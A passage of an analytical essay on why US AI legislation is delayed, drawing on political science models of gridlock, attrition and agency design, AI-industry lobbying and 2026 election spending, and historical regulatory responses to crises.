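The theory implies that changes of majority matter less than they seem to. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Newsweek. That moves the median senator, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and then either the president's signature or an override. In the example, even a president who favoured regulation would help only modestly. Supporters would then need to persuade the 41st senator, whose position is 38, and policy could move from 35 to 41 at most.

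Advances in AI can break the deadlock by changing the status quo. As AI systems become more capable, existing laws may cover less of what worries people, which in effect moves the status quo from 35 towards 0 without a vote. Nothing passes while it is at 35, but once it has fallen to 20, Congress can pass a law that moves it to 40. We should therefore expect long periods without legislation and then a fairly large law. Krehbiel found some support for the general theory in major US laws since the Second World War. Congress tended to pass more of them after elections that had narrowed the gridlock interval.

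If 67 senators publicly backed an AI bill and it never reached a vote, that would count against Krehbiel's explanation, because the obstacle would be whoever controls the agenda. *Setting the Agenda* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) argues that majority-party leaders routinely keep bills off the floor when most of their own members oppose them. AI bills that have died in committee fit that argument at least as well as they fit Krehbiel's.

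Comparisons between countries provide another test. The European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024, even though this required agreement from its Parliament and a large majority of its member governments, while the US Congress had passed nothing comparable. This difference is hard to explain by the number of veto players alone. It fits better with Tsebelis's theory, which also considers how far apart the veto players' positions are.

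### The war of attrition

In the gridlock model, a bill stalls because somebody with a veto prefers the status quo. But sometimes everyone prefers a deal to no deal, and they still go years without one because each side is waiting for the other to give in.

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen developed this idea to explain why governments let deficits and inflation continue when everybody knows they have to stop. Ending them requires higher taxes or lower spending, and the group that gives in first pays the larger share. Each group knows how much the delay hurts its own members but not how much it hurts the other group, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

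A simpler, symmetric version of their model shows how long this can last. Two sides want a law, each on its own terms. The side that concedes accepts the other's terms, and for each side, getting its own terms is worth v more than conceding. Each side loses c per year until one concedes. Both sides know v and c.

Neither side can plan to concede on a known date, because the other would simply wait for it. In the symmetric equilibrium each side's concession is unpredictable and arrives at some constant yearly rate, r. Holding out for a short time dt costs c × dt. There is a probability r × dt that the other side gives in during that time, which would be worth v. A side will only be willing to mix waiting and conceding if the two balance:

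c × dt = r × dt × v, so r = c/v.

Either side can end the contest by conceding, so the rate of agreement is twice each side's concession rate, or 2c/v, and the expected wait is v/(2c). If v = 10 and c = 1, each side's concession rate is one in ten per year, and the expected wait is five years. The chance that the two sides still have no deal is 37 per cent after five years and 14 per cent after ten.

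In this example, each side loses an average of 5 to delay, so their combined loss of 10 equals the entire value of winning. The expected remaining wait is always five years, however long the sides have already waited, so long talks are not evidence here that a law is close.

Raising the cost of delay for both sides shortens the wait. If c doubles to 2, the expected wait falls to two and a half years. But in the simple version, if only one side's costs rise, the other side oddly becomes more likely to concede. This is because in equilibrium each side has to concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. Alesina and Drazen keep each side's costs private, so the side that suffers more gives in sooner, which seems much more realistic. They also find that a more unequal division of the burden lengthens the delay, and that an equal division removes the reason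 to wait.

The American dispute over preemption looks like a war of attrition. Many AI companies want a federal law that overrides state AI laws, while defenders of the state laws want a federal law that leaves them in force. Both sides might prefer either version to no federal law. During the delay, the companies spend money complying with different rules in different states, and the other side goes years without federal oversight.

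But the delay is a war of attrition only if the parties really want regulation. A company that would rather have no federal law than a strong one loses nothing by waiting for a deal, and in that case waiting is a way of blocking one. Public statements can't settle whether a company wants a law, because it can say so without giving anything up. A better test is whether companies accept a compromise that gives them less than they asked for.

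The content of the eventual law would also help distinguish the two explanations. If the delay ended because one side conceded, the law should resemble an offer that was available years earlier. If gridlock caused the delay, the law should follow a change in the pivotal votes or in the status quo. American steamboat law looks a little like the first case, since many of the technical rules that Congress passed in 1852 had been on offer for more than a decade. But most of the obstruction came from neglect and doubt, and it's hard to identify two sides holding out for better terms.

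### Status quo bias when nobody knows who will gain

Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that a majority can reject a reform that would benefit a majority when some people can't tell in advance whether they will be among the winners. This can happen even if everyone is rational and indifferent to risk.

In their example, 100 people vote on a reform that will give 51 of them 5 dollars each and take 1 dollar from each of the other 49. If everyone knows whether they will gain or lose, the reform passes by 51 votes to 49. Suppose instead that only 49 of the winners know they will win. The other 51 people know that their group contains two winners and 49 losers, but not who the winners are. Each of them has an expected payoff of (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 dollars, a loss of about 76 cents. All 51 vote no, so the reform fails even though it would give the 100 people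 a net gain of 206 dollars.

If a government imposed the same reform anyway, the two hidden winners would learn that they had gained, and 51 people would vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik mention economic reforms in countries such as South Korea and Chile, where authoritarian governments overrode business opposition and businesses later defended the results. People may also vote for a reform that looks good on average, then repeal it when most of them turn out to have lost. The bias arises because adopting a reform reveals who gains and who loses, which lets voters correct a mistaken yes, but rejecting one leaves them without the information to correct a mistaken no.

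For AI, this explanation fits businesses better than voters. A small software company may not know whether a licensing regime would burden it with paperwork or reassure the hospitals it wants as customers. Such a company could oppose a regulator now and support it a few years after it opens. The explanation would look weak if these companies were still hostile after several years of experience with the regulator, or if the least certain companies were the most supportive of regulation from the start.

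Polls are evidence against the idea that uncertainty makes the public favour the status quo on AI. Most people support strict rules even though they have little idea how an AI regulator would affect their own job or bills. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 per cent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so support could fall once they see a bill's drawbacks. But people who vote no in the example keep exactly what they have, whereas AI will change people's lives whether or not Congress acts, so they can't expect to preserve the status quo by leaving it alone.

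### Structural choice: the opponents help to design the agency

Terry Moe (1989) begins *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* from the claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Groups that oppose an agency often can't stop it, but they usually have enough votes to demand concessions that burden it with slow procedures, divided authority and many chances to sue.

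In workplace safety, one of Moe's examples, unions wanted the Labor Department to control the whole programme, while business groups and many Republicans wanted to keep power away from a department they regarded as friendly to unions. The 1970 law let the department set standards and send inspectors, but gave appeals to an independent commission and research to an institute in a different department. Congress also limited the Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972, which generally had to invite outsiders, including industry bodies, to offer to write a safety standard before it could write one itself. Congress dropped that procedure in 1981 and told the commission to rely on voluntary standards where it could.

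Some of the limits on a new agency come from its supporters. They know their opponents may control the government in a few years and could turn the agency against its purpose, so they write detailed duties and deadlines into the law. These rules also restrict what a competent and sympathetic agency can do.

Moe's theory explains why agencies are weak better than why they take so long to create, but it does suggest one source of delay. A dispute about whether to have a regulator becomes many disputes about its appointments, evidence standards and appeals, and each can hold up the bill. If the theory is right, an AI law that passes with votes from reluctant legislators will probably split authority between departments, or require the regulator to prove harm before it can demand a company's test results. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, is more pessimistic, and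 Newsweek quotes him as saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

A law would be evidence against Moe's argument if it gave the regulator broad powers and simple procedures and still passed with the votes of former opponents. American aviation comes fairly close, because companies that had asked for federal licensing had little reason to cripple the agency that issued the licences. Newsweek reports that the AI industry is increasingly accepting regulation. The details its lobbyists ask for, such as whether the regulator could stop the release of a model, should show whether the industry is behaving like the airlines or like the opponents in Moe's examples.

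### The case for taking time

The framers of the US Constitution made lawmaking slow on purpose. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788) that the president's veto was worth having even if it blocked a few good laws, because it would also stop a number of bad ones. *Federalist* No. 62, usually credited to James Madison, warns against changing laws too often, because a merchant won't invest in a new line of business if the government may make it unlawful before the plans are complete. A company might likewise hesitate to build a safety team around a rule that the next Congress could repeal.

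Another part of the modern defence is that broad agreement makes laws durable and legitimate, because parties that helped write a law should be less eager to undo it. This is plausible. Britain's fertility treatment regulator, for example, emerged from eight years of inquiry and debate. In 2010 a new government proposed to abolish it and move its work to other bodies, but kept it after consulting on the plan. By contrast, Congress created the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with very few Republican votes. Republican senators then refused for two years to confirm a director, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff.

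Other cases suggest the opposite. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to cover catastrophic costs, by votes of 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. Many retired people were furious about the extra premiums, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes, but it survived a repeal attempt in 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency.

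Studies of larger numbers of laws and agencies give the defence mixed support:

- Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by 1997. Agencies were at greater risk when their political opponents came to power.
- Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to die when the partisan make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them.
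- Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major laws passed under divided government, when each party controlled part of the process, were more likely to be amended later.

The first two findings support the defence, because they confirm that hostile successors are a danger, and a law that both parties like should face fewer hostile successors. The third finding counts against it, because divided government forces the parties to agree, yet the resulting laws didn't last as well. This is perhaps because a compromise between distant parties contains more provisions that don't fit together. Amendment isn't always a sign of failure, though, and it would be worrying if an AI law were never amended.

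An agency's design may matter more to its survival than the size of the majority that supported it. In a later article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis found that agencies more insulated from the president lasted longer. This is probably the best argument for accepting some delay, since legislators bargain hard over insulation and bargaining takes time. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik puts more weight on what happens after a law passes. The US tax reform of 1986 had support from both parties, but later Congresses gradually added exceptions back to the tax code. Airline deregulation lasted because it transformed the industry, and the new airlines had no interest in returning to regulation.

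The evidence on legitimacy is mostly about fairness. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and found that people were more likely to see police and courts as legitimate if they thought the procedures were fair, even when the outcome went against them. This supports hearing all sides before creating an AI regulator, but it doesn't show that the hearings have to take six years.

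Taking longer does not necessarily produce broader agreement. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. During a long delay, two sides may be waiting for each other to give in, without anyone changing their mind or learning anything. Delay is useful only to the extent that people spend the time studying the problem or improving the bill.

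Durability can also be a drawback when a law needs fixing, because the veto players who delayed it are usually still there. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 after about five years of argument over how to regulate chemicals. The law let some 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new testing, and the Environmental Protection Agency restricted only five of them over the following decades. In 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos because it hadn't met the law's demanding standard of proof. Congress did not overhaul the Act until 2016.

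## Does delay make the industry harder to regulate?

AI companies keep growing while legislators negotiate, and a bigger industry has more to spend on fighting or reshaping a law. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes regulating a new technology as a race in which policymakers have to work out which rules the technology needs before the industry is powerful enough to stop them.

Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, assumes that most harms become apparent only once people use a technology widely. Policymakers therefore learn faster when the industry grows faster, but that growth also gives companies political power. At first a government could impose almost any rule, but by the time it knows which one is right, it may no longer be able to impose it. Collingridge thought late control was disruptive because so much had come to depend on the technology. In Callander's version,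 companies can block control even where it would still cause little disruption.

Callander gives no equations, but a simple example shows when a government would act too late. Suppose it learns the right rule when the industry reaches a size of 100, and the industry can block any rule once it reaches 300. An industry that doubles every year grows from 100 to 300 in about 19 months, so a government that takes three years to agree on a rule is too late. If the industry grew by 20 per cent a year, the same government would have six years. Slower growth also means the government learns the right rule later, but it then has more time to act.

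AI is much closer to the fast case. The American AI market generated about $41 billion in revenue in 2025 and by some measures has already passed $100 billion in 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study that argues for tighter limits on political spending. The 300 is much harder to place for AI, because revenue doesn't turn into political power at a fixed rate.

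### Four sources of political power

Callander argues that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, more than to opinion polls. An industry's ability to deliver votes depends on four things:

- numbers, meaning how many voters work in the industry or its supply chain
- message, or how sympathetic the public is
- money
- coverage, meaning whether those voters live where the electoral system makes them count

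AI companies have plenty of money but few other sources of political influence. Campaign Legal Center puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, but both employ few people compared with a large carmaker. Public distrust also weakens their message. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 74 per cent of Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies. Data centres spread the industry across the country, but it may be losing support in the places where it expands. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans oppose building a data centre in their area, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

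Delay can make an industry larger but also make the case against it easier to explain. In 2015 New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing services. Uber changed its app to show customers the long waits it predicted under the limit and urged them to complain, and the city backed down. By 2018 the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and Uber had more drivers, customers and money. The city council capped the number anyway, because traffic was worse and several indebted drivers had killed themselves.

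In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared company takeover rules in four countries and found that business lobbies usually got their way when voters paid no attention, but had less of an advantage when an issue became prominent. If that holds for AI, the industry will probably find it hard to stop a popular law but easier to influence the technical rules that follow, because few voters will read about them.

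### Locking in the first approach

Callander adds that early companies can use their political power against competitors. The first companies in a market are usually the first to have lobbyists. If a newcomer threatens them with a different technology, they can press for official standards that favor their own technology. Newcomers who foresee this will copy the established approach, and better alternatives may go unexplored. For example, a law requiring every AI system to pass tests designed for large language models could shut out a company whose system works differently.

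This is plausible, but an early company still has to win the political fight. Around 1890 Thomas Edison's company, which had built its business on direct current, lobbied American states for voltage limits that would have crippled its competitors' alternating current. The states refused, and alternating current became the standard. Callander gives no AI example of lock-in.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

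Organisations spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Tanglis and O'Grady calculate in *Generative Influence* that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, hardly more than in earlier years. Meta then spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

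These totals are weak evidence that regulation is getting harder. Companies lobby more when a law looks likely, so a rise may mean that regulation is closer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a jump in the third quarter, when the industry faced bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. The companies could also afford to spend many times these amounts.

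AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and a lot of the money supported regulation. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

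PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which tracks official filings, counts $36.0 million spent by groups that want lighter regulation and $26.8 million by groups that want stronger regulation. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, includes more groups and gets a total of $79 million. The cryptocurrency industry, which White also tracks, became one of the biggest corporate spenders in American politics in 2024. The AI industry's political operation copied crypto's tactics and hired some of the same people, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

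| Industry and year | Spending | Seats | Most expensive race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto, 2024 | $133 million | 67 | Ohio Senate, $40 million | Sherrod Brown, whom the industry opposed, lost |
| Crypto, 2026 | $170.5 million | 100 | Ohio Senate, $64 million | Brown won |
| AI, 2026 | $79 million | 68 | Democratic primary, New York's 12th district, about $23 million | Alex Bores, whom the two AI camps fought over, lost |

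In the New York race, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the AI groups mostly avoided close contests. A few days before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

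The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Did the money change results?

The success rates that super PACs advertise are almost useless as evidence, because a committee can raise its rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto network, claimed a rate of about 92 per cent for 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

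But the losses don't prove that the money had no effect. Many of the candidates who lost with AI or crypto support were Republicans in a year when Democrats won both chambers. It's also hard to tell how much the money contributed to crypto's great success in 2024. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat, but Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven.

Research designed to separate cause from coincidence mostly finds small effects:

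- Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, which removes differences in their talent and appeal. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point.
- Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of canvassing, calls and mail on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Persuasion seems easier in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

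The AI groups therefore had good reason to concentrate on primaries. But neither study tested the effect of spending tens of millions of dollars aimed at one candidate, and super PACs can influence politicians they never target. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage came from this kind of fear, and that the 2026 losses have reduced it.

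Money may matter more once a politician is in office. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if the office had been told that the visitors were donors. But getting a meeting doesn't necessarily change how a politician votes. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and most estimates showed no significant effect in the expected direction.

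The crypto industry still got a law it wanted in July 2025, when Congress passed the GENIUS Act. The act created federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry supported the bill because federal rules made its product more respectable. This complicates the idea that powerful industries cause delay, because an industry can also use its power to get a law it likes sooner. Callander's worry is whether the rule is good. AI companies haven't had similar success. By January 2026, Congress had repeatedly rejected attempts to override state AI laws, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026).

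### Why companies ask for regulation

Aviation companies asked for federal rules in the 1920s because the public didn't trust their product, and AI companies may have similar reasons. One serious accident could lead to restrictions on all of them, so a careful company has an interest in rules for careless ones. A law that binds everyone would also let a company that wants to spend more on safety do so without fear of losing customers to competitors that don't. Some executives probably also support rules because they believe what they say about the dangers.

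Companies can also use regulation against their competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily pay it, but a start-up may have to close. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the FDA, while its main competitors opposed it. The law restricted advertising and required FDA review of new products, but let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market without that review. The law protected the market leader, but it also gave the public a tobacco regulator after decades of failed attempts.

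Requests for regulation can be short-lived. AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and changed their message as political power in Washington shifted, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. Spending is a somewhat better signal of companies' positions than public statements, and by that measure the industry is divided.

### Would the companies write the rules?

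George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* applies this view to AI and argues that the leading companies often write the rules. Regulatory capture can therefore produce rules too weak to protect the public or strict enough to keep out competitors. Showing capture requires more evidence than a company's support for a bill. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for proof that the industry intended to move policy away from the public interest and succeeded.

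When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that he would campaign for strong AI guardrails at state and federal level, Thomas Massie responded by complaining that technology executives write their own laws. Massie thinks the executives' PACs help the industry shape regulation in ways that harm consumers. He doesn't think Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it", and wants a president and cabinet who would break the cycle. His objection applies to Public First as much as to Leading the Future, because a company with detailed knowledge of AI can influence a strict law as well as a lenient one.

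Callander answers that a divided industry can help legislators. If one company says a safety test is impossible, a competitor that already runs the test has a reason to contradict it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can reach the right decision this way if the parties' interests conflict enough and any false claims they make would be found out.

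Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Outsiders can't easily check what a company says about an unreleased model. Competitors also share some interests, such as limiting their liability for accidents, and perhaps nobody in the industry will speak up on those issues. Callander cites earlier work with Li that found more competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get companies to reveal harms. A company that exposes a danger in a competitor's model may be exposing the same danger in its own. So rivalry only partly answers Massie. It should work best on costs and technical feasibility, where companies differ, and worst on dangers common to all frontier models.

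### Callander's two remedies

One remedy is to keep market power from becoming political power by limiting how much any one company holds. Callander suggests separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with many jobs and an appealing message, for example by treating companies that build models differently from those that build applications. The 2026 elections show a weakness in this plan, because Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman didn't need to own the same company to fund the same super PAC. Separation can also be slow. The US government sued to break up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the breakup took effect in 1984.

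The other remedy is to create a dedicated AI agency early and protect it from political pressure. Callander suggests that finance would look different if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. The 60-vote requirement in the US Senate would make such an agency hard to abolish, but it also makes the agency hard to create because the agreement it requires is missing.

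The smaller version of Callander's proposal looks more achievable. Congress could name an existing agency as the lead authority on AI before the industry grows further, which would stop companies from seeking out the friendliest agency. This would still require a law, and the choice of agency would matter a great deal, because one staffed mainly by lawyers will regulate differently from one staffed by engineers.

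## Do crises shorten the wait?

Crises shorten the wait for some laws, mostly those that somebody had already drafted. The American drug law of 1938 and the consumer finance law of 2010 each passed after a disaster but began as a proposal made before it. Other disasters attracted plenty of attention but led to no new regulator.

### Why policy changes suddenly

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new policy needs a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal and political will at the same time. These develop separately, so experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem, or a problem may fill the headlines when nobody has a solution ready. Kingdon called the short periods when all three coincide policy windows. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026)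 reviews later research that divides the process into two windows. The first only gets a proposal onto the agenda. Whether it becomes law in the second depends on veto players, who can block it, and on party numbers.

A disaster can open the first window. Kingdon called this a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies his definition to COVID-19. His definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare. It must cause harm or reveal possible harm, concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. The pandemic doesn't qualify, because it spread gradually across the whole world and experts had expected something like it. Gradual job losses from AI wouldn't qualify either. A sudden AI accident might still fail the last condition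 if the company responsible kept it secret for months.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1993), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, explained why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Usually, a small group of specialists controls both the decisions on a subject and how others think about it. When outsiders begin to influence those decisions, the subject draws more and more attention and policy changes quickly. One of their main examples was American nuclear power, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and its allies dominated until environmental groups, courts and rival committees got involved.

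Krehbiel's gridlock model also predicts long quiet periods and sudden laws, but in that model attention alone changes nothing. If Congress ignored a bill for years and then passed it after a scandal, with the same members and no new information about the problem, that would be evidence for Baumgartner and Jones's theory.

Disasters can easily get too much credit for new laws, because accidents are common in dangerous industries. If notable accidents happen at random about once a year, a law passed on an arbitrary date has a 63 per cent chance of coming within twelve months after one. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars routinely describe new regulatory laws as responses to crises or scandals. Showing that a disaster mattered requires knowing which obstacle to the law it removed.

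### The poisonings of 1937

In September and October 1937, more than 100 people in 15 states died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for bacterial infections. Many were children with sore throats. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but didn't test whether it was toxic, because the law didn't require that. The FDA could seize the product only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it had none. FDA inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

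A bill to replace the old drug law was already four years old. Senator Royal Copeland had introduced it on 12 June 1933, and Congress took the final vote five years and a day later. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill, calls this "a campaign of attrition" in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He recalls that people seldom doubted some law would pass; the argument was about how strong it would be. In June 1936 the bill died because the House wanted the FTC to police drug advertising and voted 190 to 70 against giving the FDA even part of that job.

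Accounts differ on what the poisonings changed. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, credits the public outcry with propelling the bill through Congress. Cavers writes that the public hardly knew the bill existed. In five years the *New York Times* apparently put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Congress also removed an obstacle in March 1938 by giving the FTC control of drug advertising in a separate law, which settled the dispute that had sunk the 1936 bill. Opposition continued after the deaths. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, persuaded a House committee to add a clause that would have let a single district court block a regulation nationwide. The agriculture secretary said he would rather keep the old law than accept the bill with that clause.

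The poisonings had a clearer effect on the law's content. Cavers holds them directly responsible for a new requirement that manufacturers show a drug to be safe before selling it. The Senate passed a separate bill on this without debate in May 1938, and the House added a similar provision to the main bill. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June. The drafters of 1933 had not tried to give the FDA licensing powers, and Cavers thought a more ambitious bill would have been politically impossible. The disaster probably brought the law forward somewhat, and it also led Congress to give the FDA control over which new drugs could enter the market, a power missing from the earlier bills.

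In 1962 Congress strengthened the law again, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Here too, as Ballentine notes, a bill was already pending. The crisis led Congress to pass it, even though its most important new requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with birth defects.

### The financial crisis and the consumer bureau

In the summer of 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a federal agency to regulate consumer loans in an article called *Unsafe at Any Rate*. She argued that lenders could sell mortgages likely to leave families without their homes, even though safety rules stopped companies from selling toasters likely to catch fire. Several federal agencies had some power over consumer lending, but overseeing it was not the main job of any of them.

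The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. The new Obama administration adopted the idea of a consumer finance agency in June 2009, and the president signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 21 July 2010. The bureau opened exactly a year later. It took over staff and powers from other agencies, but it couldn't supervise payday lenders and other non-bank companies until it got a director in January 2012. It announced its first enforcement action, against the bank Capital One, in July 2012. Nearly four years passed between Lehman's collapse and that action, even with a ready proposal and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

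The 2008 election also helped create the bureau. Democrats gained eight Senate seats, and the final bill passed the Senate 60 to 39, with three Republican votes. The crisis contributed to those gains, so nobody can neatly separate the two effects. Opponents still won concessions of the kind Moe describes. Congress put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve instead of making it a separate agency, exempted most car dealers, and let a council of other financial regulators overturn its rules.

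### Disasters that produced no regulator

In September 2017 Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, announced that hackers had stolen personal data, later found to cover about 147 million people. Congress had been considering data security bills since 2005. In January 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner proposed a new office in the FTC to supervise credit bureaus. Congress instead passed a law in May that let people freeze their credit files for free. Earlier bills had stalled partly over whether federal law should override state laws, and the breach did not settle that dispute.

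Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 caused visible damage, and Birkland credits the outrage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and people already disagreed bitterly about nuclear power.

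| Shock | Existing proposal | Result | Time from shock to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug poisonings, autumn 1937 | Copeland's bill, 1933 | Stronger powers for the FDA, June 1938 | 8 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* spill, March 1989 | Oil spill bills, mid-1970s | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Warren's article, 2007 | A new regulator, July 2010 | 22 months |
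| Equifax breach, September 2017 | Data security bills, 2005 | Free credit freezes, May 2018 | No regulator |

A proposal existed in all four cases, so having one ready is not enough, and neither is visible harm. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research finding that single events rarely create an opportunity to change policy, and that experience of the same problem has to build up first. The steamboat explosions of 1824 and 1830 fit this pattern, since neither produced a law.

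Only the financial crisis led to a new regulator. The drug and oil spill laws mainly gave more power to existing agencies, which is easier to agree on. A dedicated AI regulator would have to start from nothing, so the consumer bureau's 22 months are a better guide than the drug law's eight months.

### AI regulation without a disaster

Governments acted on AI more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although no AI disaster had occurred. An analysis from June 2026 combined a database of worldwide news, Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events between 2015 and 2025. The list averaged about one event every seven months before the release and one a month afterwards. News coverage of AI in that period was unusually positive, which suggests that governments may respond to anything prominent enough, even if it doesn't frighten them.

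The analysis could not establish what caused the increase. Search interest predicted more positive coverage, but positive coverage didn't predict search interest, so journalists may have been following the public. Once the analysis accounted for search interest, the amount of news coverage didn't help predict regulatory events. But the tests couldn't show whether public attention led to regulation or whether attention, new AI capabilities and new rules were all increasing together, since any two things that rise over the same years will be correlated. The list also counted regulatory events of any kind, so the sevenfold increase doesn't measure progress toward creating an AI regulator.

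Schiff (2024) found better evidence that the public can lead politicians. In Signé's summary, public attention to AI on social media came before attention in Congress, but only when people were discussing its economic side. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, even though members of Congress were talking about ethics more. If that still holds, public alarm about jobs should influence Congress more than alarm about the values built into AI systems.

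### The alarm of autumn 2026

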